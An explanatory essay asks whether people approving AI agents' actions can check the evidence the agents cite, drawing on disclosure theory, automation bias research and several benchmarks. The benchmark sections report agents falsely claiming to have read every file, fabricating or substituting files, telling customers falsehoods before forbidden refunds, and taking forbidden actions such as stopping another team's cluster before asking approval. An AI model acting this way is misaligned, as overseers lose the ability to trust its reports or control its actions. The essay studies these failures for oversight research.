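# Can people who approve AI agents' actions verify the evidence the agents supply?

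## What an approver is shown and what checking it would involve

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending email and making payments. Each action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the exact arguments the model has chosen. Companies rarely let agents do everything without permission, so before certain calls the software around the model pauses and asks a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the action. The approver sees the request in a screen or message called the approval prompt. Often the agent also argues for the action and cites evidence, such as a log, a ticket or a test that passed. The argument and its evidence together are called the justification.

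Approval prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. The law also relies on human approval. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can override them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Company policies often grade an agent's autonomy by whether a person approves its actions, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the approvals are a formality, the agent has more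 autonomy than the policy states.

### From proposed action to executed action

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a tool call reaches an approver. The model proposes the call, and the software checks it against its permission rules. If a rule allows the call, it runs at once. Otherwise execution stops, and the developer's application receives the tool's name and arguments and displays them to a person, who can allow the call as written, edit it before it runs, or refuse it. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and may try something else. The pause can last indefinitely. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a similar guide from the cloud company Cloudflare, includes some approval gates that can stay open for months or years.

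Settings determine which calls trigger the pause, usually based on what the calls change. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. An agent edits files in the user's own project without asking, asks before writing anywhere else in the home directory, and always asks before submitting a workflow. Reading needs no approval, so the agent can inspect events, logs and documentation freely. This rule is sensible for preventing damage, but agents collect evidence largely by reading, so they do it without the approver present. When a prompt appears, the searches are already over, and the approver learns about them from the agent.

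Sometimes a second model reviews an agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of its coding tool Claude Code start most interactive sessions in this mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for the company's coding agent, Codex. People still see prompts when they choose manual approval or when a rule requires a human answer.

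### Who writes the prompt

Several parties shape an approval prompt. To request a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes), Claude fills in three fields: the command, a description and a time limit. The application supplies the "Allow this action?" text and the buttons, and its developer decides which fields to display. Toolmakers can also affect whether a prompt appears. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always asks before a call to an outside app if the tool's own label marks it as destructive, so that guarantee depends on the label being accurate.

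The same model writes the command and the description, but the command deserves more trust because it is what will run. If it names the wrong file, it will act on that file, and an approver who reads it closely can catch the mistake, though not always, since a command may call a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. The description has no effect on what runs, so it can be entirely wrong without changing what the command does.

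Ordinary program code can also write descriptions. In Cloudflare's sample code for expense approvals, it builds the message by inserting the amount from the expense record, so the two amounts always match. The sample's pending request has fields for the amount, description, requester and time, but none for a receipt. The common Claude tools that Anthropic lists also have no field for evidence. The agent has to put any evidence in its free text, either in the description or in the conversation above the prompt.

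Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts in their sample by what they show. Some products display only "Allow this action?". Others show the raw command, the command with a note on its risks, a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after, a plan, or a summary that the approver can expand. The raw command on a single line is the most common in practice, and the authors consider it shallow compared with a file comparison or a plan. All six formats describe the action or its risk, but none is meant to show what the agent's reasons are based on.

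The records behind the prompt have the same problem, because by default an agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026). In one of the paper's worked cases, the agent's log lists three emails, while an independent gateway shows four. An auditor with only the agent's log could not have discovered the fourth, because the log would look the same if that email had never been sent.

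### Four ways evidence can fail

Evidence can be *fabricated*, meaning that the agent cites a source, a result or an action of its own that does not exist or never happened. The approver has to check whether it is real. *Misattributed* evidence is real but concerns a different object, version or source from the one the agent attaches it to, so the approver has to check that they match. *Selective* evidence is true and about the right object, but the agent leaves out relevant facts that point the other way or does not disclose a gap in its search. To catch this, the approver has to ask what the agent omitted. *Stale* evidence was true when the agent gathered it but is no longer true when the approver decides or the action runs, so the approver has to check whether it still holds.

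None of these definitions depends on the agent's intent. The approver sees the same prompt and has to do the same checking whether the agent fabricated a test result or misreported one by mistake.

Three of the four questions are easy to turn into a specification. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) does something close to this for agents that work on computer networks. In its design, each required piece of evidence has a source location, an exact query, a test for success and a freshness rule, and software outside the agent's control fetches the result. The location and query address existence and whether the evidence concerns the right object, and the freshness rule addresses staleness. Detecting omissions also takes a list, fixed in advance, of every required observation. For example, confirming a link between two network devices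 requires one observation from each end. A person looking at an approval prompt seldom has such a list.

### The storage-volume example

Suppose a company has given an agent the job of cutting storage costs. The company has servers in Frankfurt and Dublin, and both groups can read a shared storage volume called archive-07. On Thursday an engineer finds this request waiting:

> Command: `delete-volume archive-07`
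>
> Description: archive-07 is unused. The access log has no reads in the past 90 days. The owner confirmed in a ticket that the team has moved its data. The backup passed a restore test on Monday.

A restore test loads a backup onto a spare machine to check that it works. A mistaken deletion would take an afternoon to undo if the backup works, but would be permanent if it doesn't.

All three citations are faulty. The agent searched only the Frankfurt access log, so it missed a reporting job in Dublin that reads the volume every month. The owner had closed the ticket when the agent read it on Monday, but reopened it on Wednesday after finding files that had never moved. The restore test has two versions, which look identical in the prompt. In the first, nobody ran the test. In the second, it passed, but on a different volume called archive-01.

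| Fault | What the approver has to open | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Selective: the log search covered Frankfurt only | The logging system, to see which regions the search covered and to repeat it for the rest | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Stale: the owner has reopened the ticket | The live ticket | 1 minute |
| Fabricated: no restore test ran | The backup system's job history, searched for archive-07 | 5 minutes |
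| Misattributed: the test ran on archive-01 | The test's own record, down to the name of the volume | 2 minutes |

The times are estimates for an engineer who knows these systems and already has access to them. Someone who has to request access to the backup system may wait a day.

The ticket is quick to check because there is a link to it and its status is at the top. Rereading the agent's quotation from it would not help, since the quotation is accurate. The test on archive-01 is also quick to check, but the check is easy to get wrong because the record exists and shows a pass, and an approver who stops there will be satisfied. The fabricated test has no record, so the engineer searches, finds nothing, and then has to decide whether the test never happened or they searched in the wrong place.

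The log is the hardest evidence to check. Every line the agent cites is genuine, so studying those lines more closely wouldn't reveal the fault. The prompt doesn't mention Dublin, so the engineer would find the fault only by already knowing that servers elsewhere can read the volume, or by thinking to ask whether they can.

In all four cases the engineer has to access the system that holds the original. The agent wrote the justification, so a copy of the log that it saved to a file, or its summary of the test run, gives the justification no independent support.

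Checking the whole request therefore takes about fifteen to twenty-five minutes, while reading the command and pressing a key takes a few seconds. Wang and colleagues note that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. Few of those would include three citations, but checking two dozen that did would take six hours at fifteen minutes each. Approvers are therefore unlikely to check everything, though usage data would be needed to establish how often they say yes.

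Telling people to be careful does not shorten any of these steps. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that although the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, its focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are urged in guidelines and interfaces to audit and double-check, while the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent".

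Even a thorough check can be out of date by the time the action runs. If the engineer approves on Thursday and the deletion runs on Friday night, the ticket may have changed again in between. Some systems tie an approval to one exact action, so that it lapses if the action changes, but it usually doesn't lapse if the evidence changes. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, the code-hosting service, whose approval gates cover the state of the code change but not a frozen copy of the evidence.

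### Judging the action and judging the evidence

The engineer could review this request conscientiously without checking any of the evidence. They could ask whether the command names the same volume as the description, whether deleting it fits the agent's task, and whether anyone can undo the deletion. They could largely answer these questions about the action from the tool call and some general knowledge. But to find out whether archive-07 is really unused, they would have to look beyond the command and check the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a problem that agent approval adds to the older problems of permission screens and security warnings: the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside it.

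The accuracy of the evidence doesn't determine whether the action is safe. If archive-07 is unused, deleting it does no harm even if the agent invented the restore test. Or every citation might be accurate, but the command might delete archive-70 instead of archive-07.

Practitioners mostly describe judging the action an agent wants to take. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' permission requests. Their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment it was running in. The soundness of the agent's evidence is not among these main factors. Familiarity may partly stand in for it, since someone who has come to trust an agent has less reason to check its evidence. The findings rest on people's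 own accounts of their habits, so they cannot show which problems anyone would have caught.

People do not always use evidence that is easy to reach. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that shows users the web pages behind an agent's finished answer, so the users were not approving a pending action. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own verification. Others mainly checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without closely examining whether those steps were correct.

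The unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that approvers allowed when they should have refused, doesn't measure whether approvers checked the evidence. An engineer who refuses every deletion on principle would get a perfect score on archive-07 without opening the log, the ticket or the backup system.

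## Theory: what to expect when the party seeking approval supplies the evidence

Checking the archive-07 request would take the engineer fifteen to twenty-five minutes. Economic models of checking evidence can help explain when that effort is worthwhile and what an interested party will show to someone whose consent it needs. Psychologists have long studied why people who supervise machines stop looking closely, though that research began with the task of noticing that a machine has gone wrong, rather than checking evidence. None of this theory can establish how often agents supply bad evidence or how often approvers miss it, and its predictions hold only where its assumptions do.

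### What a check is worth

Suppose an approver can either approve at once or check the evidence first and refuse if the check reveals a fault. Let q be the chance that the evidence is bad, d the chance that a check reveals it, L the loss that a refusal then avoids, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

Suppose d is 0.8, L is $500, and a check takes three minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, so c is $3. A check then saves $8 on average if one request in fifty has bad evidence (q = 0.02), but only 80 cents if one in five hundred does (q = 0.002). It is worth its $3 cost when q is above 0.0075, or about one request in 133. This assumes that the approver knows q and that sound evidence never fails the check. L also has to be an average, since some actions with bad evidence are harmless.

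The value of d depends on the fault. It is zero for rereading the log lines cited for archive-07, so that check is worthless however much is at stake. Repeating the search in every region would probably reveal the Dublin job, but would cost $10 to $20 at $60 an hour.

A better agent has a lower q, so an approver who was right to check a mediocre agent's evidence may also be right to stop when a better agent replaces it. Long queues raise c, the cost of a check. Checking forty requests a day at three minutes each takes two hours, and if colleagues are waiting, each check may cost $10. At $10, checking is no longer worthwhile even when q = 0.02.

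If requests are independent, skipping every check is as reasonable as skipping one. At q = 0.002, ten thousand checks would cost $30,000 and save $8,000. Checking is worth more when requests share a fault. Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that a broken search tool has corrupted the evidence in 500 requests across a company. Whoever finds the fault in time to warn everyone saves $250,000, so the first check is worth $400. But each approver counts only the request on their own screen and values the check at 80 cents, less than the $3 it costs, so nobody checks. Approvers also have too little reason to check when the loss falls mostly on other people. An approver who would bear $50 of a $500 loss gains only 80 cents from checking, even at q = 0.02.

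Approvers who skip checks also stop learning what q is. Even a hundred clean checks in a row don't rule out q = 0.02, because an agent with that q would produce such a run about one time in eight. Occasional random checks are worth more than the inequality suggests because they also inform later decisions.

High stakes can justify a check even when failures are rare. At q = 0.002, a $3 check pays once the loss exceeds $1,875. But in the archive-07 request, the size of the loss depends on one of the agent's claims, the restore test. The engineer should check that claim before using it to justify skipping the others.

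### When silence counts as bad news

The inequality takes the quality of the evidence as given. Disclosure theory concerns what a sender with something to gain will reveal, and its classic result is surprisingly optimistic. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller does best by disclosing the exact number, because sceptical buyers assume the worst case consistent with any vague statement.

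In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but cannot misreport them. An approver could apply the same scepticism to the archive-07 request and take its omission of Dublin as a sign that somebody there uses the volume.

Both results hold only if the reader can verify the claims. Grossman reasons that if verification is free, honest sellers will guarantee what they say, and buyers will treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. An approver who followed this reasoning would give no weight to a citation that nobody can open. Beyond that, the models don't cover fabricated or misattributed evidence, because they assume that sellers don't lie.

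The reader must also know what information the sender has. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why company managers still withhold information. In one, investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent may have nothing to disclose.

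In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and that sellers have counted the apples in only three boxes out of four. Sellers who counted fewer than about 33 apples do best by saying nothing, because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers who never counted. A quarter of all boxes are uncounted and hold 50 apples on average, and another quarter are counted but hold fewer than 33, with an average of about 17. A buyer who sees no label should therefore expect about 33 apples, which is more than any silent seller who counted actually has. If sellers counted 96 boxes in 100, the cutoff would fall to about 17 apples, and if buyers knew that every seller had counted, it would fall to zero.

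An approver is usually in the position of these less fortunate buyers, because the prompt looks the same whether the agent searched the Dublin log and found reads, searched it and found none, or never searched it. A complete record of the agent's searches, written by software that the agent cannot edit, would let the approver tell these cases apart. Dye's later model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* supports this remedy, since a firm in the model withholds less as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information. But the record restores disclosure only of what the agent has seen, and for archive-07 it would list only the Frankfurt search.

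An approver may also lack the time to read the whole record. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose an agent runs twenty tests whose scores are random numbers between 0 and 100, and the approval prompt has room for three. The best three will average about 90, although the tests mean nothing. These scores will impress an approver who thinks the agent ran only three tests, but should not impress one who knows it ran twenty. An approver with no time to read all the results would therefore still benefit from seeing the number of tests, taken from a record the agent cannot edit.

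### Choosing where to look

A sender who has to report everything can still choose what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a sender can gain from this choice, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order and which questions to ask witnesses, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and draws the correct statistical conclusion from its result.

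Suppose that 30 of every 100 proposed actions are right, and that the approver allows any action with at least a 0.5 chance of being right. Without evidence, the approver refuses them all. The investigation that gets the sender the most approvals supports all 30 right actions and 30 of the 70 wrong ones. Half of the 60 supported actions are right, which just meets the approver's standard, so the approver allows all 60, including the 30 wrong ones.

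| Evidence per 100 requests | Approved | Wrongly approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Everything relevant | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Sender's choice, approver requires 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Sender's choice, approver requires 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the approver makes 70 correct decisions using the sender's evidence, the same number as by refusing everything, so the evidence benefits only the sender. A threshold of 0.9 suits an approver for whom a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and it requires the sender to supply much better evidence.

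This arithmetic applies even if the agent doesn't intend to persuade anyone. If its search habits happen to produce support for three-sevenths of wrong actions, the approver faces the same 60 requests. Searching only the Frankfurt log could be such a habit, because the agent reports the result accurately but the search was unlikely to find a problem.

But without intent, or training that has a similar effect, there is no reason to expect a rate of exactly three-sevenths. It could be lower or higher than the rate a calculating prosecutor would choose. If the agent finds support for three-fifths of wrong actions, 72 requests arrive with support and 42 of them are wrong. An approver who knew the rate would refuse all 72. One who took the evidence at face value would approve them all and be wrong 58% of the time. The share of approved requests that are wrong is therefore limited to half only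 when approvers know how the agent selects its evidence, and real approvers rarely do.

The prosecutor also has to commit to the investigation before seeing its result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) links the value of that commitment to the randomness in the prosecutor's best investigation, which incriminates some innocent defendants and clears others. A deployed agent is a little like a prosecutor who has committed, because the same model with the same tools searches in much the same way for thousands of approvers.

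Approvers who don't know an agent's habits can estimate them from past cases. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who must assess a prosecutor's honesty from a limited sample. The judge does best with a sample of a certain size. A little uncertainty makes the prosecutor provide more information than in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, because a prosecutor who misleads more often risks looking untrustworthy in the sample. That risk would discipline an agent only if its developer used the results of such spot checks to correct it.

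The persuasion model fits less well when agents are usually right. If 95 actions in 100 are right and the approver requires only a 0.5 probability that an action is right, the approver will approve without evidence, and an agent that only wants approval has no reason to supply any. Where the model does fit, a complete record of the agent's searches is not enough, because the judge in the model already knows everything the prosecutor did. It would help more if someone other than the agent decided which searches a request requires, as in the network design that fixes its list of observations in advance.

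### Why people stop watching reliable machines

So far we have assumed that approvers weigh up each check and skip it only when it isn't worth doing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a harder problem, which is that people may be unable to do the checking designers leave to them. She wrote about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over in an emergency. But experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

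Operators who only watch also lose the skill and knowledge they would need to intervene. Manual operators sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation. Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approver who must type a volume's name into a confirmation box could likewise do so without noticing which volume it is.

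Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions and can only ask whether they seem acceptable, however much attention they pay. This is less of a problem for checking an agent's evidence than for judging its choice of action. An engineer who couldn't have planned the storage clean-up as well as the agent did can still open a ticket and see that its owner has reopened it.

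The half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to approval prompts, because a prompt interrupts the approver when a decision is needed. The approver only has to notice that a request differs from the sound ones before it. Later experiments with approvers test what happens over a session.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains the failures through attention. People become complacent about a machine when they are also doing manual tasks that compete with it for their attention. Automation bias, which the review treats as an overlapping problem, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine didn't point it out, as when an engineer never thinks of Dublin. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the engineer approves the deletion because the agent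 described the volume as unused. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

This account predicts something different from the checking inequality. An approver who skips checks because they aren't worth the effort should start checking again when the stakes rise. If the cause is attention, the approver may open the restore-test record, see a pass, and still not notice that it belongs to archive-01.

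### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply this line of work to AI agents and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user must pursue their own goal while approving actions, following a plan and judging output that arrives faster than anyone can read it. Repeated prompts wear down attention. Over time, people who delegate their work get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so they get worse at both. Mitchell and colleagues apply their argument both to noticing dangerous actions and to checking evidence, which they treat as parts of one job.

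The slogan goes further than the evidence, much of which concerns the effects of using AI. Someone may well lose the ability to judge code by no longer writing it, but reviewing requests need not have the same effect. An engineer who investigates ten deletion requests a week might become very good at it. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that with agents, the user and the overseer are usually the same person. This is a fair reply for a programmer working alone with a coding agent, but a weaker one for a company whose approvers still do the underlying work themselves.

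Their evidence is also indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of tedium and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. Neither measures whether approvers get worse at checking an agent's citations after months on the job. Faster approvals would not settle the question, because approvers should spend less time checking an agent that has improved. Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. This difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it.

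Of their remedies, planting known errors in an agent's output would test the claim most directly, because an approver who still catches them has not lost the skill. Planted errors would also raise q, and with it the value of checking, if approvers had something to lose by missing them. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The other remedies include asking approvers what assumption an approval rests on and comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. The proposed training in scepticism and self-monitoring is harder to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training does not prevent automation bias. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of a solution that makes its problem worse to the field's own standard remedies of training,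 procedures, design and automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would make agents more like the prosecutor. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating a system. If tired approvers accept whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the agent will learn to select what wins approval, even if no one intended it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not measure it. They also note that developers are moving towards training on feedback from other AI models, which would weaken the loop but also make human correction less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues want developers who do train on approvals to audit them against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent.

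## Benchmarks: how often agents misstate their own work under test

Whether a check is worth doing depends partly on q, the chance that an agent's evidence is bad. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, can help estimate q because researchers who know what happened in a task can compare it with what the agent reported. The four studies below measure the evidence agents supply. None of them includes a human approver, so they can't show whether people would notice a dangerous action or check the evidence for it.

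### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied overclaiming, or reporting work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's tool calls and their results. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five assignments: auditing a billing service's security, reviewing cloud infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each involves 100 to 519 files and ends in a one-page brief. The prompts also ask the agent to say how it scoped its review.

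Eight commercial models worked in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, worked in Claude Code. Each model attempted each assignment 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involve code, which left 1,140 runs. Every assignment is short enough for each commercial model to take in at once, so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room.

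The researchers counted a file as touched, meaning the agent had looked at it, if the agent received through a tool at least one line that appears in that file and no other file of the assignment. Reading the first few lines or running a search that returned a single line could be enough, but seeing the file's name was not. They also counted files read by subagents, which the first agent starts and instructs.

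Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge compared the final report from each of those runs with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the untouched files. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete reviews. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

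Some of the false claims were specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payment service's 221 modules and said it had read all of them, "not a sample". Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote accurately that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. This is selective evidence, like the log search for archive-07 that covered only Frankfurt. Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission. It claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in 66%.

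Agents can also clearly report gaps in their work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each assignment, so they could also measure what the skipped files cost.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
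| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files, claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files, did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files, admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. These figures pool all five assignments, so they partly reflect which assignments were hard. Admissions were more common in the proof review, whose defects are also harder to find. But skipping files clearly matters, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had received only some or none of them.

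An approver sees only the reports, so doesn't know which reviews were incomplete. In 988 runs the agent admitted no gap, but 622 of those reviews (63%) had one. On assignments like these, an approver who read silence as bad news, as Grossman's sceptical buyer does, would be right more often than not.

### Requiring agents to delegate

If agents skip files because the reading is long and tedious, splitting it among subagents might help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models in 1,200 new runs on the same assignments. They told the agents in half the runs to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, and the rest to do everything themselves.

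Delegating work to subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty.

An approver has to combine the two effects. Without delegation, 534 reports admitted no gap, and 276 of them (52%) came from incomplete reviews. With delegation, 183 of 588 such reports (31%) did. A report that admitted no gap was therefore more trustworthy with delegation, because there were far fewer gaps to leave out.

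### The AI judge and the file-reading test

Software computed the 67.9% figure directly from the traces, but the 80.4% figure depends on the AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the agent's report and the coverage data but not the trace itself. The judge assessed all 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading.

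This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could misread the same phrase eight times. A claim to have read all 240 files is hard to misread. The omissions are more open to dispute, because someone has to decide what a reader would take "cross-checked" or "evaluated" to mean. Even if every omission is excluded, 36% of all runs contain explicit false claims.

File reading makes a good test because a trace can show whether it happened, but the test doesn't catch partial reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run that counts as complete, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of their lines, and reported that it had read all 240. A trace can't show whether the agent understood what it read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in a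 corrected form and said it had checked the argument line by line.

Smyth and colleagues also made the assignments hard on purpose. They spread the evidence for defects across connected files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, and refined the assignments mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. Their rates apply to long, tedious reviews, and may be a fair guide for an approver about to merge a large code change based on an agent's review. There is much less reason to expect the same rates for the archive-07 request, which rests on one log search, one ticket and one test.

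### False statements before forbidden actions

Agents in OverclaimBench report on finished work, whereas *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) counts false statements that agents made before acting, to a customer who was about to approve or refuse the action. Of the four studies, it comes closest to measuring bad evidence in an approval prompt. It analyses published conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings in a mock database. The database accepts changes that the airline's written policy forbids, so following the policy is up to the agent.

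The researchers first compared each of 894 changes with the policy and the state of the database, and labelled 227 as forbidden and 667 as allowed. An AI judge then checked whether, before each change, the agent had told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. It found such a statement before 60 of the forbidden changes (26%) and before none of the allowed ones.

A second, blind review upheld 97% of the cases the judge had flagged. It also found false statements the judge had missed, and correcting for these raises the estimate from 26% to about 40% of forbidden changes. This implies that the judge overlooked roughly a third of the false statements. The review covered only 30 of the allowed changes and found no false statements among them, so the estimate of zero for allowed changes is less well tested than the 26% for forbidden ones.

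In one conversation on 15 May, a customer asked to cancel an economy ticket without insurance and get a full refund. The policy allowed this within 24 hours of booking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the customer that the booking had been made on 12 May, "which is within the last 24 hours", and that a refund was due. The customer agreed, and the agent refunded $490. Catching the error would have taken no research, because the agent's message contained both dates.

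Fayyazi and colleagues describe the agents as fabricating the authorisation. Simple error could also explain the contrast between 26% and zero. An agent that miscounts the days will say something false and break the rule, whereas an agent making an allowed change can give true reasons for it. One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that not knowing that a change is forbidden can lead to such violations, at least in other models. They placed three open-weight models at 99 points where the original agents had broken the rules, and the models made a forbidden change at between 6% and 40% of them. When the conversation included a truthful answer that the change was not allowed, two of the models never made it and the third did so once.

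The simulated customer is also an unusual approver. The customer in the refund example wanted the money, and the airline lost from the false statement. An engineer responsible for archive-07 would have more reason to question the agent's case. The four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, all date from early 2025, so the 26% may be far from the rate for current models.

The same paper describes a problem that an approver would find even harder to see. On a separate benchmark of mock office and server tasks, some newer open-weight agents took a forbidden action and then asked for permission as though they hadn't yet done it. An approver who refused such a request would believe they had prevented the action. One agent stopped a computing cluster that another team had reserved, then asked for permission to stop it, citing a monthly saving of $3,400.

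In about 8% of 1,081 violations where the agent had already seen the fact that made the action forbidden, it made a late request, asking for approval after it had acted. The agent's final report was false after 70% of the violations with a late request and 8% of the others. Part of this gap comes from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which often made late requests and gave a false report about 70% of the time whether or not it had made one. The other two models rarely made late requests, but their false reports were 11 to 23 times as common after violations with a late request as after those without. The reasons given in a late request can all be accurate, so an approver who checks them would still need a record of whether the action had already run.

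### Broken tools and missing files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, most released in 2025, on 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics. Each task had a built-in fault that made it impossible to complete as instructed. An agent could respond honestly only by reporting the problem or saying where its answer really came from.

| Fault | What counted as misreporting | Average | Range across models |
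|---|---|---|---|
| Tools cannot open the file | Confident answer, failure not mentioned | 63% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacks the information needed | Confident answer, problem not mentioned | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| File will not open, but one with a similar name will | Using the second file without saying so | 54% | 2.5% to 90% |
| No tool for downloading the file | Failed download not mentioned | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
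| File to download does not exist | Failed download not mentioned | About 60% | 0% to 82.5% |

An agent that uses the similarly named file produces misattributed evidence, like the restore test on archive-01. The download tasks also produced fabricated evidence. Agents wrote a fake file, saved it under the requested name and treated it as the original in 22% of the tasks with no download tool and about 45% of those where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues did not count a fake if either the file or the agent's reply hinted that it was synthetic. An approver who opened one of these files would find a plausible document, and would need to know who had created it or look for the original to detect the fabrication.

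The high rates depend partly on how the tasks were worded. Many of the tasks in the first two rows required an answer in a fixed format, such as a single multiple-choice option, which leaves little room to mention a failure. When the researchers removed that requirement for three of the models, the rates fell from between 88% and 95% to between 48% and 73%. In a separate test, they told the same models to report problems and not to guess, and the rates fell from between 64% and 83% to between 25% and 50%. An approval prompt with room for only a short description may have a similar effect to a fixed format, but the researchers did not test one.

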